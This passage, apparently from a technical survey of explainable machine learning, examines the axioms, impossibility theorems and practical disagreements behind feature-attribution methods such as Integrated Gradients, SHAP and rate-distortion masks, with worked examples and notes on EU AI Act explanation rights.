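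The two methods can give different attributions when f is not of this special form. If x1² replaces x1, Integrated Gradients from (0,0,0) gives (2/3,1/3,0), but the Shapley values stay at (1/2,1/2,0) because they use only inputs of 0 and 1. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x1,x2) at (1,3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients assigns the whole output to x1 because it is the smaller input all along the path, while Shapley values split the output equally between x1 and x2. These researchers admit that preferring one result to the other is "somewhat subjective".

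### How unique are the methods?

Sundararajan and colleagues also claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along some path from baseline to input, are the only methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the null-player axiom. They took this uniqueness theorem from work on cost sharing, where serving more demand never lowers the total cost. But raising an input can lower a network's output, and Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that the claim is false for networks. Methods whose paths double back on themselves also satisfy the four axioms, and they can give a feature a negative score even when no step towards the input lowers the output.

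Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, that rules out these negative scores. The remaining methods average over paths along which no feature reverses direction. Integrated Gradients uses only the straight-line path. Shapley values with a fixed baseline average over n! paths, along which features change one at a time from their baseline values to their actual ones.

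Singling out Integrated Gradients requires still more axioms, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that several different lists are sufficient. One list includes proportionality, which says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the scores are proportional to the inputs. For (x1 + x2)³ at (5,1), Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of five to one, while Shapley values give 170 and 46. Proportionality is a reason to use Integrated Gradients for anyone who finds it compelling, but it is a much less obvious requirement of fairness than the rule that a feature with no effect gets no credit.

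A more basic difficulty is that the Shapley axioms apply to a value function that someone has already chosen. For the three-input example at (1,1,0), all of the following scores satisfy all four axioms:

| Absent features are | Value to divide | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair coin tosses | 0.625 | 0.417 | 0.292 | −0.083 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sundararajan and Najmi list more versions in use, such as retraining the model without the missing features, and conclude that this variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong, because the theorem still rules out every other way of dividing a given value function. But it doesn't determine which row of the table a user should report.

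Attributions can also satisfy the axioms for the value function but violate them for the network. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = x + y, where each input is 1 or 2. If x is 2 with probability 0.9 and y is 2 with probability 0.1, then at (2,2) the SHAP value of x is 0.1 and that of y is 0.9. The values differ even though the network treats x and y identically, because a 2 is much more surprising in y. When features are correlated, a value function based on conditional expectations can give credit to a feature that the network ignores.

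Linearity is the most disputed of the four axioms. Li and colleagues object that it gives many different value functions the same Shapley values. They judge a ranking of features by revealing the features from highest to lowest and adding up the values reached along the way. They prove that, with three or more features, a value function can be altered so that the best ranking changes but the Shapley values stay the same. They also found two value functions of four features for which the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each function but the worst possible for their sum. They instead choose the scores whose sums come closest to v over all subsets, which means giving up efficiency as well as linearity. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how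 a model behaves.

### When exact Shapley values mislead

Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have developed a logic-based critique of SHAP. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. At (1,1,0) in the three-input example, the only such set contains x1 and x2, so x3 is irrelevant, yet its SHAP value is −0.083. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) examines whether SHAP can make worse errors by ranking irrelevant features above relevant ones or giving relevant features a score of 0.

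An irrelevant input can score higher than a relevant one. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, the group's 2026 overview, includes a model with two binary inputs. If x1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 = 0, the output is −0.5 when x2 = 0 and 1.5 when x2 = 1. At (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the output, so x2 is irrelevant. The expected output is 0.75 when neither input is known, 1 when only x1 is known and 1.25 when only x2 is known. Learning x1 first raises the expectation by 0.25, while learning it second lowers it by 0.25. These changes cancel, so x1 gets a score of 0, while x2 gets 0.25. These scores are exact, so the problem isn't estimation error. Averaging over random inputs isn't the cause either, since a fixed baseline of (0,0) still gives x2 the higher score, 1 compared with 0.5 for x1. The overview also describes the same reversal in models with real-valued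 inputs and no sudden jumps.

One reply is that relevance and attribution are different measures and need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that if a feature of paramount importance can score 0, it is hard to see what meaning the scores could have that wouldn't mislead people. But the 0 has a definite meaning: learning x1 moves the expected output up as often as down, and by the same amount. The example shows that 0 doesn't mean "played no part in the decision", as it is commonly read, but SHAP remains valid as a measure of average shifts in expectation. Defenders of SHAP also point to its record in science and business, including papers in leading journals. The overview replies that popularity doesn't establish rigour, and that the main conclusions of studies relying on SHAP need reassessment.

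The critics do not reject Shapley values themselves. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the value function in *On Correcting SHAP Scores*, and Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue in *The Explanation Game* for keeping the Shapley formula with a new value function. The overview recommends one that assigns 1 to a subset of features if it guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. The two-input model then gets scores of (1,0), and the three-input example gets (1/2,1/2,0). Every irrelevant feature scores 0, and every relevant one scores more than 0.

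This correction has drawbacks. A subset that preserves the decision in 99% of cases scores as low as one that preserves it in none, and for numerical outputs the user has to choose how small a change counts as no change. Checking for a guarantee is also infeasible for complex networks, so the group's tool, nuSHAP, checks only a sample of inputs. The overview compares its rankings with SHAP's on a scale where 1 means that the top features agree perfectly. The average ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises to 0 for a network that reads handwritten digits. The overview describes these results as showing "essentially no correlation", which is hard to reconcile with the iris figure. The results confirm that the choice of value function makes a large practical difference, but they can't show which choice is right.

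### Rebuilding from simpler pieces

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* argues that the usual axioms are too restrictive. It proves that any method satisfying completeness, linearity and the null-player axiom gives scores equal to the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the scores also vary smoothly with the model, the remainder is small when the network is nearly linear. This helps explain why supposedly different methods often produce similar maps. But the bound on the remainder grows with the network's curvature and the number of features, so it is loose for large, strongly curved networks.

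The paper keeps only linearity and starts from functions simple enough to explain directly. Each is 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. A feature gets credit if its value lies within the box's range for that feature, and the credit is larger when the ranges for the other features are wide, because those conditions are then easy to meet. Any continuous function is approximately a weighted sum of such boxes, so linearity extends the scores to whole networks. With two features, the score of x1 becomes

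φ₁(x) = ∫₀¹ f(x1,y) dy,

the average output with x1 held fixed. In the three-input example the same rule gives (0.75, 0.5, 0.25), the values of knowing each feature alone. These scores have no baseline to subtract, so x3 gets a positive number even though it makes the decision less likely, and a feature that the network ignores gets the average output instead of 0. Other rules for scoring the boxes lead to other existing methods. The disagreement over axioms thus returns as a disagreement over how to explain a box.

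Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, keep completeness but change the path. They object that the straight line used by Integrated Gradients can run through odd regions far from the input. When they moved a bump in a two-dimensional function around a circle, always far from the input, its scores changed substantially as the bump crossed the line. They also criticize SHAP for revealing each feature all at once. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad probability distribution for each feature and gradually narrows it around the actual value, attributing the change in expected output at each step to the features.

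The three-input example shows how this connects the two older methods. Reveal-IG follows the expected output along the path from (0.5,0.5,0.5) as each coin toss shifts gradually from fair to certain, and gives the attributions (0.417, 0.292, −0.083). The baseline (0.5,0.5,0.5) makes sense as a description of three fair coins, although the original network could never accept it as an input.

Murphy and Shrestha compared Reveal-IG with seven other gradient and path methods, using 1,000 photographs and two image networks. Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure they report. Its lead was largest on tests that distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, and smaller on tests that use only the size of the scores. Completeness holds for the expected output under the distributions at the two ends of the path, and for images the final distribution still contains some noise. The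 user has to choose the starting distribution, the amount of noise left at the end and how quickly each feature's distribution narrows.

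## The case that scores for single decisions say little about complex networks

A method can satisfy every axiom without giving users the information they need. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would have helped. A hospital wants to know whether its X-ray classifier reacts to a watermark in the corner of the image. Both want to know how the output would change if one feature changed, and many people infer this from the feature's score. They take a positive score to mean that raising the feature raises the output, and a score of zero to mean that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that an eligibility rule had no effect on the study's measure of survival. Sceptics argue that such inferences are unsafe when the network is complex, and two groups have proved theorems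 to this effect.

### One score, opposite slopes

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of a score as a statistical test. The user has two hypotheses about what the network does when one feature moves a short distance from its actual value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user sees only the scores, and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that depends on them. Two numbers measure how good the test is:

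- specificity = the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true
- sensitivity = the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true

Each is the worst case over all the networks that fit the hypothesis in question. A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and one who always rejects gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Guessing always gives a sum of 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients,

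specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

No way of reading the scores is therefore reliably better than guessing.

An example with one feature, whose baseline is 0 and actual value is x = 1, shows why. One network computes f(x) = x. Another computes g, which rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls linearly through 1 at x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output minus the baseline output, which is 1 for both networks. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of g is −1. If a user who sees a score of 1 rejects "rising" with probability τ, the specificity is at most 1 − τ, because of f, and the sensitivity is at most τ, because of g.

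The reverse can also happen. A function that stays at 0.5 until x = 0.5 and equals x from there on behaves exactly like f near x = 1, but its score is 0.5.

With several features, completeness fixes only the sum of their scores. But if a network is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a method that satisfies linearity must score each feature as if its function were the whole network, so the one-feature argument applies to each feature.

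The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near x with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition. For linear models, which do not, SHAP and Integrated Gradients do show how the output depends on each feature. The three-input example also falls outside the theorem, because its inputs take only two values.

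The plain gradient avoids this failure. It returns 1 for f and −1 for g, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can distinguish a sensitive output from a flat one for small enough changes to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do worse because their scores also depend on what the network does near the baseline, which may be far from the input being explained. The gradient can also mislead for larger changes, such as a doubling of income.

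### Are the bad cases typical?

The theorem concerns worst cases, and training might rarely produce a network like g, so Bilodeau and colleagues also look at averages. They take f(x) = axⁿ − x at x = 1, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time. For n = 2 and a baseline that is 0.87 or −0.87 with equal probability, the signs differ when a is between 0.5 and about 4, which happens 31% of the time.

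Their condition on the baseline is too weak, however. It requires only that the average of Xⁿ lies between 1/2 and 1, where X is the baseline value. A fixed baseline of 0.9 meets this condition, but the signs differ only when a is between 0.5 and 0.526, which happens about 1% of the time. So even in this simple family, how often the sign is misleading depends heavily on the baseline.

Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the output. This showed whether raising the feature raises the output on average, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to the feature. They then tried to answer the same two questions from the scores.

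SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image results may matter less in practice, because the tests concerned single pixels and people usually read a heat map by region. Both questions are also local, which puts methods that compare the input with a distant baseline at a disadvantage, but people do use such scores to answer them.

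Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on enough altered inputs to find out. Suppose that the output can't change faster than L times the change in a feature, and that the user wants to detect any bump of height ε within a window of width δ. Such a bump is at least 2ε/L wide, so a random query lands on it with probability 2ε/(Lδ). After n queries,

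sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, a bump of 0.01 and a window of 0.05, each query succeeds with probability 0.4, and five queries find the bump 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, and for large networks the provable limits on L are usually very loose.

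### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly how much an explanation reveals about a network to someone who already knows its output. Suppose this person otherwise knows only that the network belongs to some class of functions. The output at x rules out every function that gives a different output there, and the explanation then rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. They call an explanation informative if this second step makes the class of remaining functions less complex.

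They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels. Draw n inputs, toss a coin to give each one a label σ of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class F that agrees best with the labels. The average result is the Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ(F) = E[ sup (1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where the supremum, in effect the maximum, is over all functions f in F. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because random labels agree with it as often as they disagree. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1 and the class can match any set of labels, the complexity is 1.

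In the three-input example, scores can reveal a great deal about the function. Of the functions that take three binary inputs and output 0 or 1, 128 give a 1 at (1,1,0). The occlusion scores (1,1,0) reveal the output at two further inputs, which leaves 32 functions. The SHAP scores (0.417, 0.292, −0.083) leave only one. Much of this narrowing comes from completeness. The scores add up to 0.625, so the average output must be 0.375, which means that exactly three of the eight inputs give a 1. Only 21 functions meet that condition, and the individual scores rule out all but one of them.

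This works because the class is so small. For d features, SHAP provides d equations about 2ᵈ − 1 unknown averages. With 30 features, that is 30 equations and about a billion unknowns. Günther and colleagues prove that common explanations are uninformative for rich classes of functions and become informative when the class is restricted:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
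| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions whose slope is limited and changes at a limited rate |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor (a rule under which most inputs get the same label) | trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | trees up to a fixed depth; trees of any depth, if the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual (some input that gets a different label) | trees of any depth; all continuous functions | trees up to a fixed depth; functions with a limited slope, if the explanation also gives the output at the new input |

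The proofs for gradients rely on the model class being rich enough to allow small local changes to a function. Any differentiable function can be altered in a tiny region around x to have the required gradient there, without changing its values at the n random inputs, so it fits the labels as well as before. Tiny ripples are enough to make the gradient of even a linear function uninformative, so a network that is roughly simple overall can still have uninformative gradients.

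The result is more surprising for SHAP, which also uses inputs far from x. But its scores depend only on the overall average and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A deep tree can fit the random labels inside tiny boxes that contain none of those inputs.

Developers can also make an explanation informative by adding a description of a whole region to the usual description of a point or an average. One option is to guarantee that the gradient changes slowly within a stated distance of x, which makes the explanation informative if the network's slope is limited everywhere. Another is to report the nearest input with a different label, which guarantees that every closer input has the same label as x. This is informative even for the class of all continuous functions.

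Ulrike von Luxburg, who co-wrote the paper, had made a similar case in a 2023 workshop talk. According to Jessica Hullman's report on a statistics blog, von Luxburg argued that explanation methods have guarantees in simple settings, where people hardly need explanations.

The two sets of theorems differ over the gradient. Günther and colleagues find it uninformative about differentiable functions in general, but an applicant can still use it to learn whether a tiny rise in income would raise the output. Rademacher complexity measures what one can infer about other inputs, and the applicant may care only about their own case. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that explanation algorithms examine other inputs to produce their results, so it makes little sense to judge each explanation in isolation. This reply is convincing for SHAP, but less so for a gradient used only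 to ask about tiny changes.

Their definition also classifies explanations only as informative or uninformative, with no degrees. If the slope can't change, the function is linear and the gradient describes it completely, whereas the gradient is uninformative if the slope can change at any rate. Any limit in between counts as informative, however loose it is. A trained network with fixed weights may well fall in between, and the theorems don't yet show how much its explanations reveal. Restricting the class of functions need not ruin performance, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature.

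### When methods disagree

The theorems concern what a user can learn from one method, but people often use several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. The interviewees did not expect the scores to match, because the methods use different units. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the denial or against it.

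Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that sorts news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 means identical rankings). Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

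Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The gradient and SmoothGrad both measure slopes, and they agreed with each other on the tabular data. Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input both measure contributions, and they also agreed with each other, but the two pairs disagreed. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider the question of which explanation is correct usually ill-posed. That defends the methods, but it doesn't help a user who can't tell what a given score measures. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations and asked how they would choose, 86% of the answers amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or to not knowing.

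*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds a similar conflict between SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model, using feature rankings averaged over many loans. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them quite differently, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) kept the method fixed and varied the model. Across 24 datasets, pairs of models that made the same predictions had clearly different SHAP rankings (correlation below 0.5) in 35.4% of comparisons. In one example, two models both rate a defendant as high-risk, but one gives most weight to prior convictions and the other to age. Two models can assign the same labels and still compute different functions, and faithful explanations should then differ, so the disagreement isn't necessarily a fault in SHAP. But the explanation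 a defendant receives can depend on which model was chosen, even when that choice doesn't change the risk rating.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them. This changes the network being explained, and the methods could still agree on a wrong explanation.

Moshkovitz and colleagues see disagreement as one symptom of researchers developing methods before deciding what the methods are for. Of the researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. More than half had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29.4% partly because it had rigorous research behind it. Nearly a quarter had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful to the model or had assumed they were.

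Moshkovitz and colleagues consider the objection that deep learning also succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They reply that progress in deep learning could be clearly measured by the accuracy of predictions, while research on explanations has no comparable measure. They do not call for a halt to new methods. Of their respondents, 44.1% said that explanations had helped significantly and another 32.4% said moderately. However, people who found the tools useful may have been more likely to answer, and earlier research found that some users are enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

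### Rudin's argument and the defence of approximation

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) describe Rudin's central argument in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. An explanation that matched the network completely would be a copy of it, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Rudin adds that a heat map shows which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them.

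This proves that a short explanation is incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be true. "Setting x1 to 0 changes the output" is exactly true of the three-input example, though it omits most of what the network does. Rudin's argument is strongest where an interpretable model performs about as well as the black box, because an approximate explanation then risks error for little gain. The argument is weaker where no such model exists, as with large language models.

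Hatherley and colleagues defend approximate explanations by pointing to their effects. Doctors' own explanations often fail to describe how they reached their judgements, and people rely on them anyway. In a 2024 study of lung lesions in chest X-rays, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw heat maps. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Another study found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed.

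Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other experiments have had worse results. In some, explanations made people more likely to accept a system's output uncritically or lowered the combined accuracy of the human and the system. Even the good results can't establish that the scores were right, because a heat map could help a radiologist just by drawing attention to a suspicious patch, whether or not the network used it. That help is enough if the aim is a better diagnosis.

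A researcher can use scores to find a hypothesis and then test it by other means. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes a study of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. Explanations of a network trained on images of the tissue led the researchers to examine fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin. They measured the distances and found that fat cells were closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index. The finding depends on the measurements, so it would hold even if the scores that prompted it had been misleading.

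Oh calls this use of approximations "bounded factivity" and argues that an explanation can support understanding without being wholly true, as long as its users state its limits and test what follows from it. Oh admits that the argument relies mainly on one case and gives no measurable standard for how accurate an explanation has to be. The argument also offers little to the loan applicant, who usually has no independent way to test what the explanation suggests.

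### The right to an explanation in EU law

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. People can demand a clear and meaningful explanation from the organisation that used the system if such a decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems.

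Günther and colleagues find it "hard to imagine" that current explanation algorithms could be appropriate under the Act, unless the developer also guarantees that the network is simple or that the explanation holds throughout a region. The theorems do not establish this conclusion. Article 86 doesn't mention feature scores, and it requires an account of one decision, while the paper defines informativeness by what one can infer about the whole network. A lender might satisfy the article by describing the procedure and the main facts it relied on.

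The sceptics' case is stronger when the applicant wants to contest the decision. In the talk that Jessica Hullman described, von Luxburg pointed out that a company may not want to reveal the real reason for refusing a loan. Since different methods give different explanations, the company can choose one that is faithful by some definition and still hides what matters. An applicant who receives only a list of scores cannot detect this, and would learn more by running the network on altered versions of the application.

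## The case for information, first form: the smallest part of the input that preserves the decision

A loan applicant who can run the network on altered applications still has to summarise the results, and one way is to name a set of entries that is enough for the decision. We call such a set sufficient. For example, income and existing debts are sufficient if keeping them fixed almost always preserves the refusal, whatever the rest of the form contains. Anyone with access to the network can check this by fixing those two entries, filling in the others at random and counting how often the application is still refused. Looking for the smallest sufficient set resembles lossy compression, which discards the parts of a file that make little difference to the result.

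### Distortion and rate

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, turned this resemblance into a definition. Keep the features in a set S at their values in the input x, draw the others at random, and call the result y. The distortion of S is half the expected squared change in the output:

D(S) = E[½(f(x) − f(y))²].

The rate is |S|, the number of features kept. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number that holds the distortion to a limit ε:

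R(ε) = min{|S| : D(S) ≤ ε}.

If the output is always 0 or 1, the distortion is half the probability that the decision flips. For the three-input example at (1,1,0), with coin tosses for the missing features, this gives:

| Features kept | Probability that f stays 1 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| {1} | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| {2} | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {3} | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 0 |
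| {1,3} | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| all | 1 | 0 |

So R(0) = 2, with the set {1,2}, and R(0.125) = 1, with {1}. R(0.3125) = 0, because even the empty set meets that limit.

Macdonald and colleagues also call a set δ-relevant if the decision stays the same with probability at least δ. For a yes-or-no network, this means a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2. Here {1} is 0.75-relevant and {1,2} is 1-relevant.

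Sets leave out some of the information in scores, such as the negative SHAP value of x3. Keeping x3 makes the decision less stable, so the best sets omit it, and a reader can't tell whether an omitted feature counts against the decision or has no effect. There may also be more than one smallest set. At (1,1,1), both {1,2} and {1,3} preserve the decision with certainty, and reporting only one makes the feature it leaves out look unimportant.

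### Why the smallest set is hard to find

Checking a given set takes little computation. If the decision survives 75% of the time, 1,000 random fill-ins will usually estimate that rate to within three percentage points. But d features have 2ᵈ subsets, and Macdonald and colleagues report that there is no general shortcut for searching them. For δ of at least 1/2 and below 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k features exists is NP^PP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem in the class NP^PP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PP contains problems that depend on whether more than half of all possible random draws succeed, which can require exact counting. NP^PP combines the two, since one has to guess a set and then count the fill-ins that preserve the decision. The result is for logical circuits with fair-coin inputs, and ReLU networks of moderate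 size can reproduce these circuits.

Approximating the smallest set is also hard. Keeping all d features gives a set at most d times as large as the smallest one. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1.

The proof starts from SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula Φ true. From a formula with d variables, build the function

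f = Φ(u₁, …, u_d) OR (v₁ AND v₂ AND … AND vₘ),

where each uᵢ is itself the AND of q separate inputs. Now explain the decision at the input where everything is 1. The output there is 1 because all the v's are 1.

- If some assignment satisfies Φ, keep the inputs behind the variables that are true in it. Each of the other variables is the AND of q coin tosses, which is almost always 0. The random fill-ins therefore nearly always reproduce the satisfying assignment, and the set has at most dq features.
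- If no assignment satisfies Φ, the output can only be 1 when every v is 1, so a relevant set has to contain nearly all of the v's.

With ten variables and δ = 0.9, q = 7 is enough. A satisfiable formula then has a relevant set of at most 70 features, while with 7,001 v's added, any relevant set for an unsatisfiable formula has at least 7,000. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 99 of the smallest set's size would distinguish the two cases and so solve SAT.

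Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, relaxed the problem by leaving a gap between the probabilities at which a set counts as relevant and those at which it does not. Random sampling is then enough to check a set, but the limit on approximation stays the same, so exact counting is not the only obstacle. The problem is somewhat easier for simpler models such as decision trees, for which *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shows that it drops from NP^PP to NP.

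These are worst-case results, and the formulas in the proof look nothing like a trained image classifier. A simple search may well find small sets in practice, but there is no general guarantee of how close in size they are to the smallest.

### Soft masks

The practical method of Macdonald and colleagues, rate-distortion explanation (RDE), replaces the set with a mask of numbers sᵢ between 0 and 1. Each feature becomes a mixture of its actual value and a random value nᵢ:

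yᵢ = sᵢxᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)nᵢ.

Gradient descent then searches for the mask that minimises D(s) + λΣsᵢ. The second term is an L1 penalty, which pushes unneeded entries towards 0, and λ sets the size of the penalty for keeping a feature. If each feature in the three-input example is either kept or dropped entirely, the objective is 2λ for keeping {1,2}, 0.125 + λ for keeping {1}, and 0.3125 for keeping nothing. The smallest of these is {1,2} when λ is below 0.125, {1} when it is between 0.125 and 0.1875, and the empty set above that.

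Estimating D by sampling can be slow, so Macdonald and colleagues split it into two parts:

D = ½(f(x) − mean of f(y))² + ½(variance of f(y)).

The method needs only the mean and variance of the output. It treats the signal entering each layer as Gaussian, computes the mean and variance after the weights and the ReLU, and passes a Gaussian with those values to the next layer. For example, a Gaussian signal with mean 0 and variance 1 leaves a ReLU with mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The calculation is approximate because the true signal after the ReLU is not Gaussian. In this example, it is zero half the time.

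Macdonald and colleagues tested RDE on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on one that classifies photographs from STL-10. For an image of a six, the mask highlighted an area near the top that distinguishes a six from a zero or an eight. They also compared RDE with seven other methods on 50 images from each dataset. Starting from a random image, they restored the original pixels in the order of each method's scores and recorded the distortion. Distortion fell fastest for RDE on the digits, but on the photographs RDE led only while few pixels had been restored. The results show that the approximations work, but because the test measures almost exactly what RDE minimises, it can't show that low distortion is the right goal.

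λ sets the penalty on the size of the explanation, so the user can't choose the size directly. Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe*, instead limit the sum of the mask to a chosen k. At each step, their algorithm moves the mask part of the way towards the k features that currently appear likely to reduce distortion most. Masks fitted for one value of k did worse at others, and averaging masks for several values gave a better overall ranking. Optimising the ranking directly worked best on the digits, but it needs a matrix with a row and a column for every feature, which is about 23 billion entries for a photograph with 150,528 colour values.

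### Wavelets and other representations

Masks over pixels tend to look like scattered dots. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) introduced CartoonX, which applies the mask to wavelet coefficients instead. These coefficients describe an image as a sum of patterns at different positions and scales. A few coarse patterns cover a large smooth area, while sharp edges need many fine ones. The penalty therefore leaves detail only where the decision depends on it and blurs the rest. Wavelet compression of images works similarly, but it keeps the coefficients that best preserve the picture rather than the network's output.

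In one example, a network labelled a photograph of a man holding a dog as "diaper". In the CartoonX image the man seems to be holding a baby, which suggests that the network associates the pose with babies and babies with diapers. This hypothesis is plausible but is based on one picture, and testing it would require changing the pose or the dog and running the network again. Some CartoonX images made no sense to the researchers. On 100 random photographs, CartoonX reached low distortion with a smaller share of coefficients than the pixel methods needed. It took 45 seconds to explain an image that Integrated Gradients explained in half a second.

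*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) extends the approach to any way of describing an input, including the frequencies in a sound recording and the buildings in a map of radio reception. Despite the word "black-box" in the title, the model has to be differentiable, because the search for a mask uses its gradients. The mask values don't add up to the model's output. Kolek and colleagues defend this by arguing that a single pixel has no meaning of its own, so the aim should be to find a relevant group rather than to divide credit among its members.

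### Does the theory of compression apply?

Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta explain the analogy with a story. Alice has a picture that a network labels "monkey", and she may send Bob only a few of its pixels. Bob fills in the rest at random and runs the network. Alice should send the pixels that make "monkey" the most likely result.

In Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, the rate is the mutual information between a source and its reconstruction, measured in bits. His main theorem is that a long sequence of messages can be compressed to that many bits per message, but no fewer, without exceeding the allowed distortion. No coding theorem carries over to RDE, which explains a single input, has no code, and defines its rate as a number of features. The 2019 paper says only that the terminology "is borrowed from information theory", and its hardness proofs come from logic and the theory of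 computation.

The number of features needed also depends on how the input is described. If a network's output depends only on the direction of a point from the origin, both of the point's Cartesian coordinates may be needed to preserve it, but in polar coordinates the angle is enough. Counting features leaves out the information needed to identify which ones were kept. To send 100 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, Alice needs 800 bits for their values, at 8 bits each, and about 427 more to tell Bob their positions.

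We can link distortion more closely to information theory by measuring it as the number of bits needed to record the network's decision for someone who knows only the kept features. For a network with definite answers, this is −log₂ of the probability that the decision stays the same. At (1,1,0), the distortion is 1.415 bits for the empty set, 0.415 bits for {1} and 0 for {1,2}. The sets rank in the same order as before, because both measures fall as that probability rises.

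### Learning to select by mutual information

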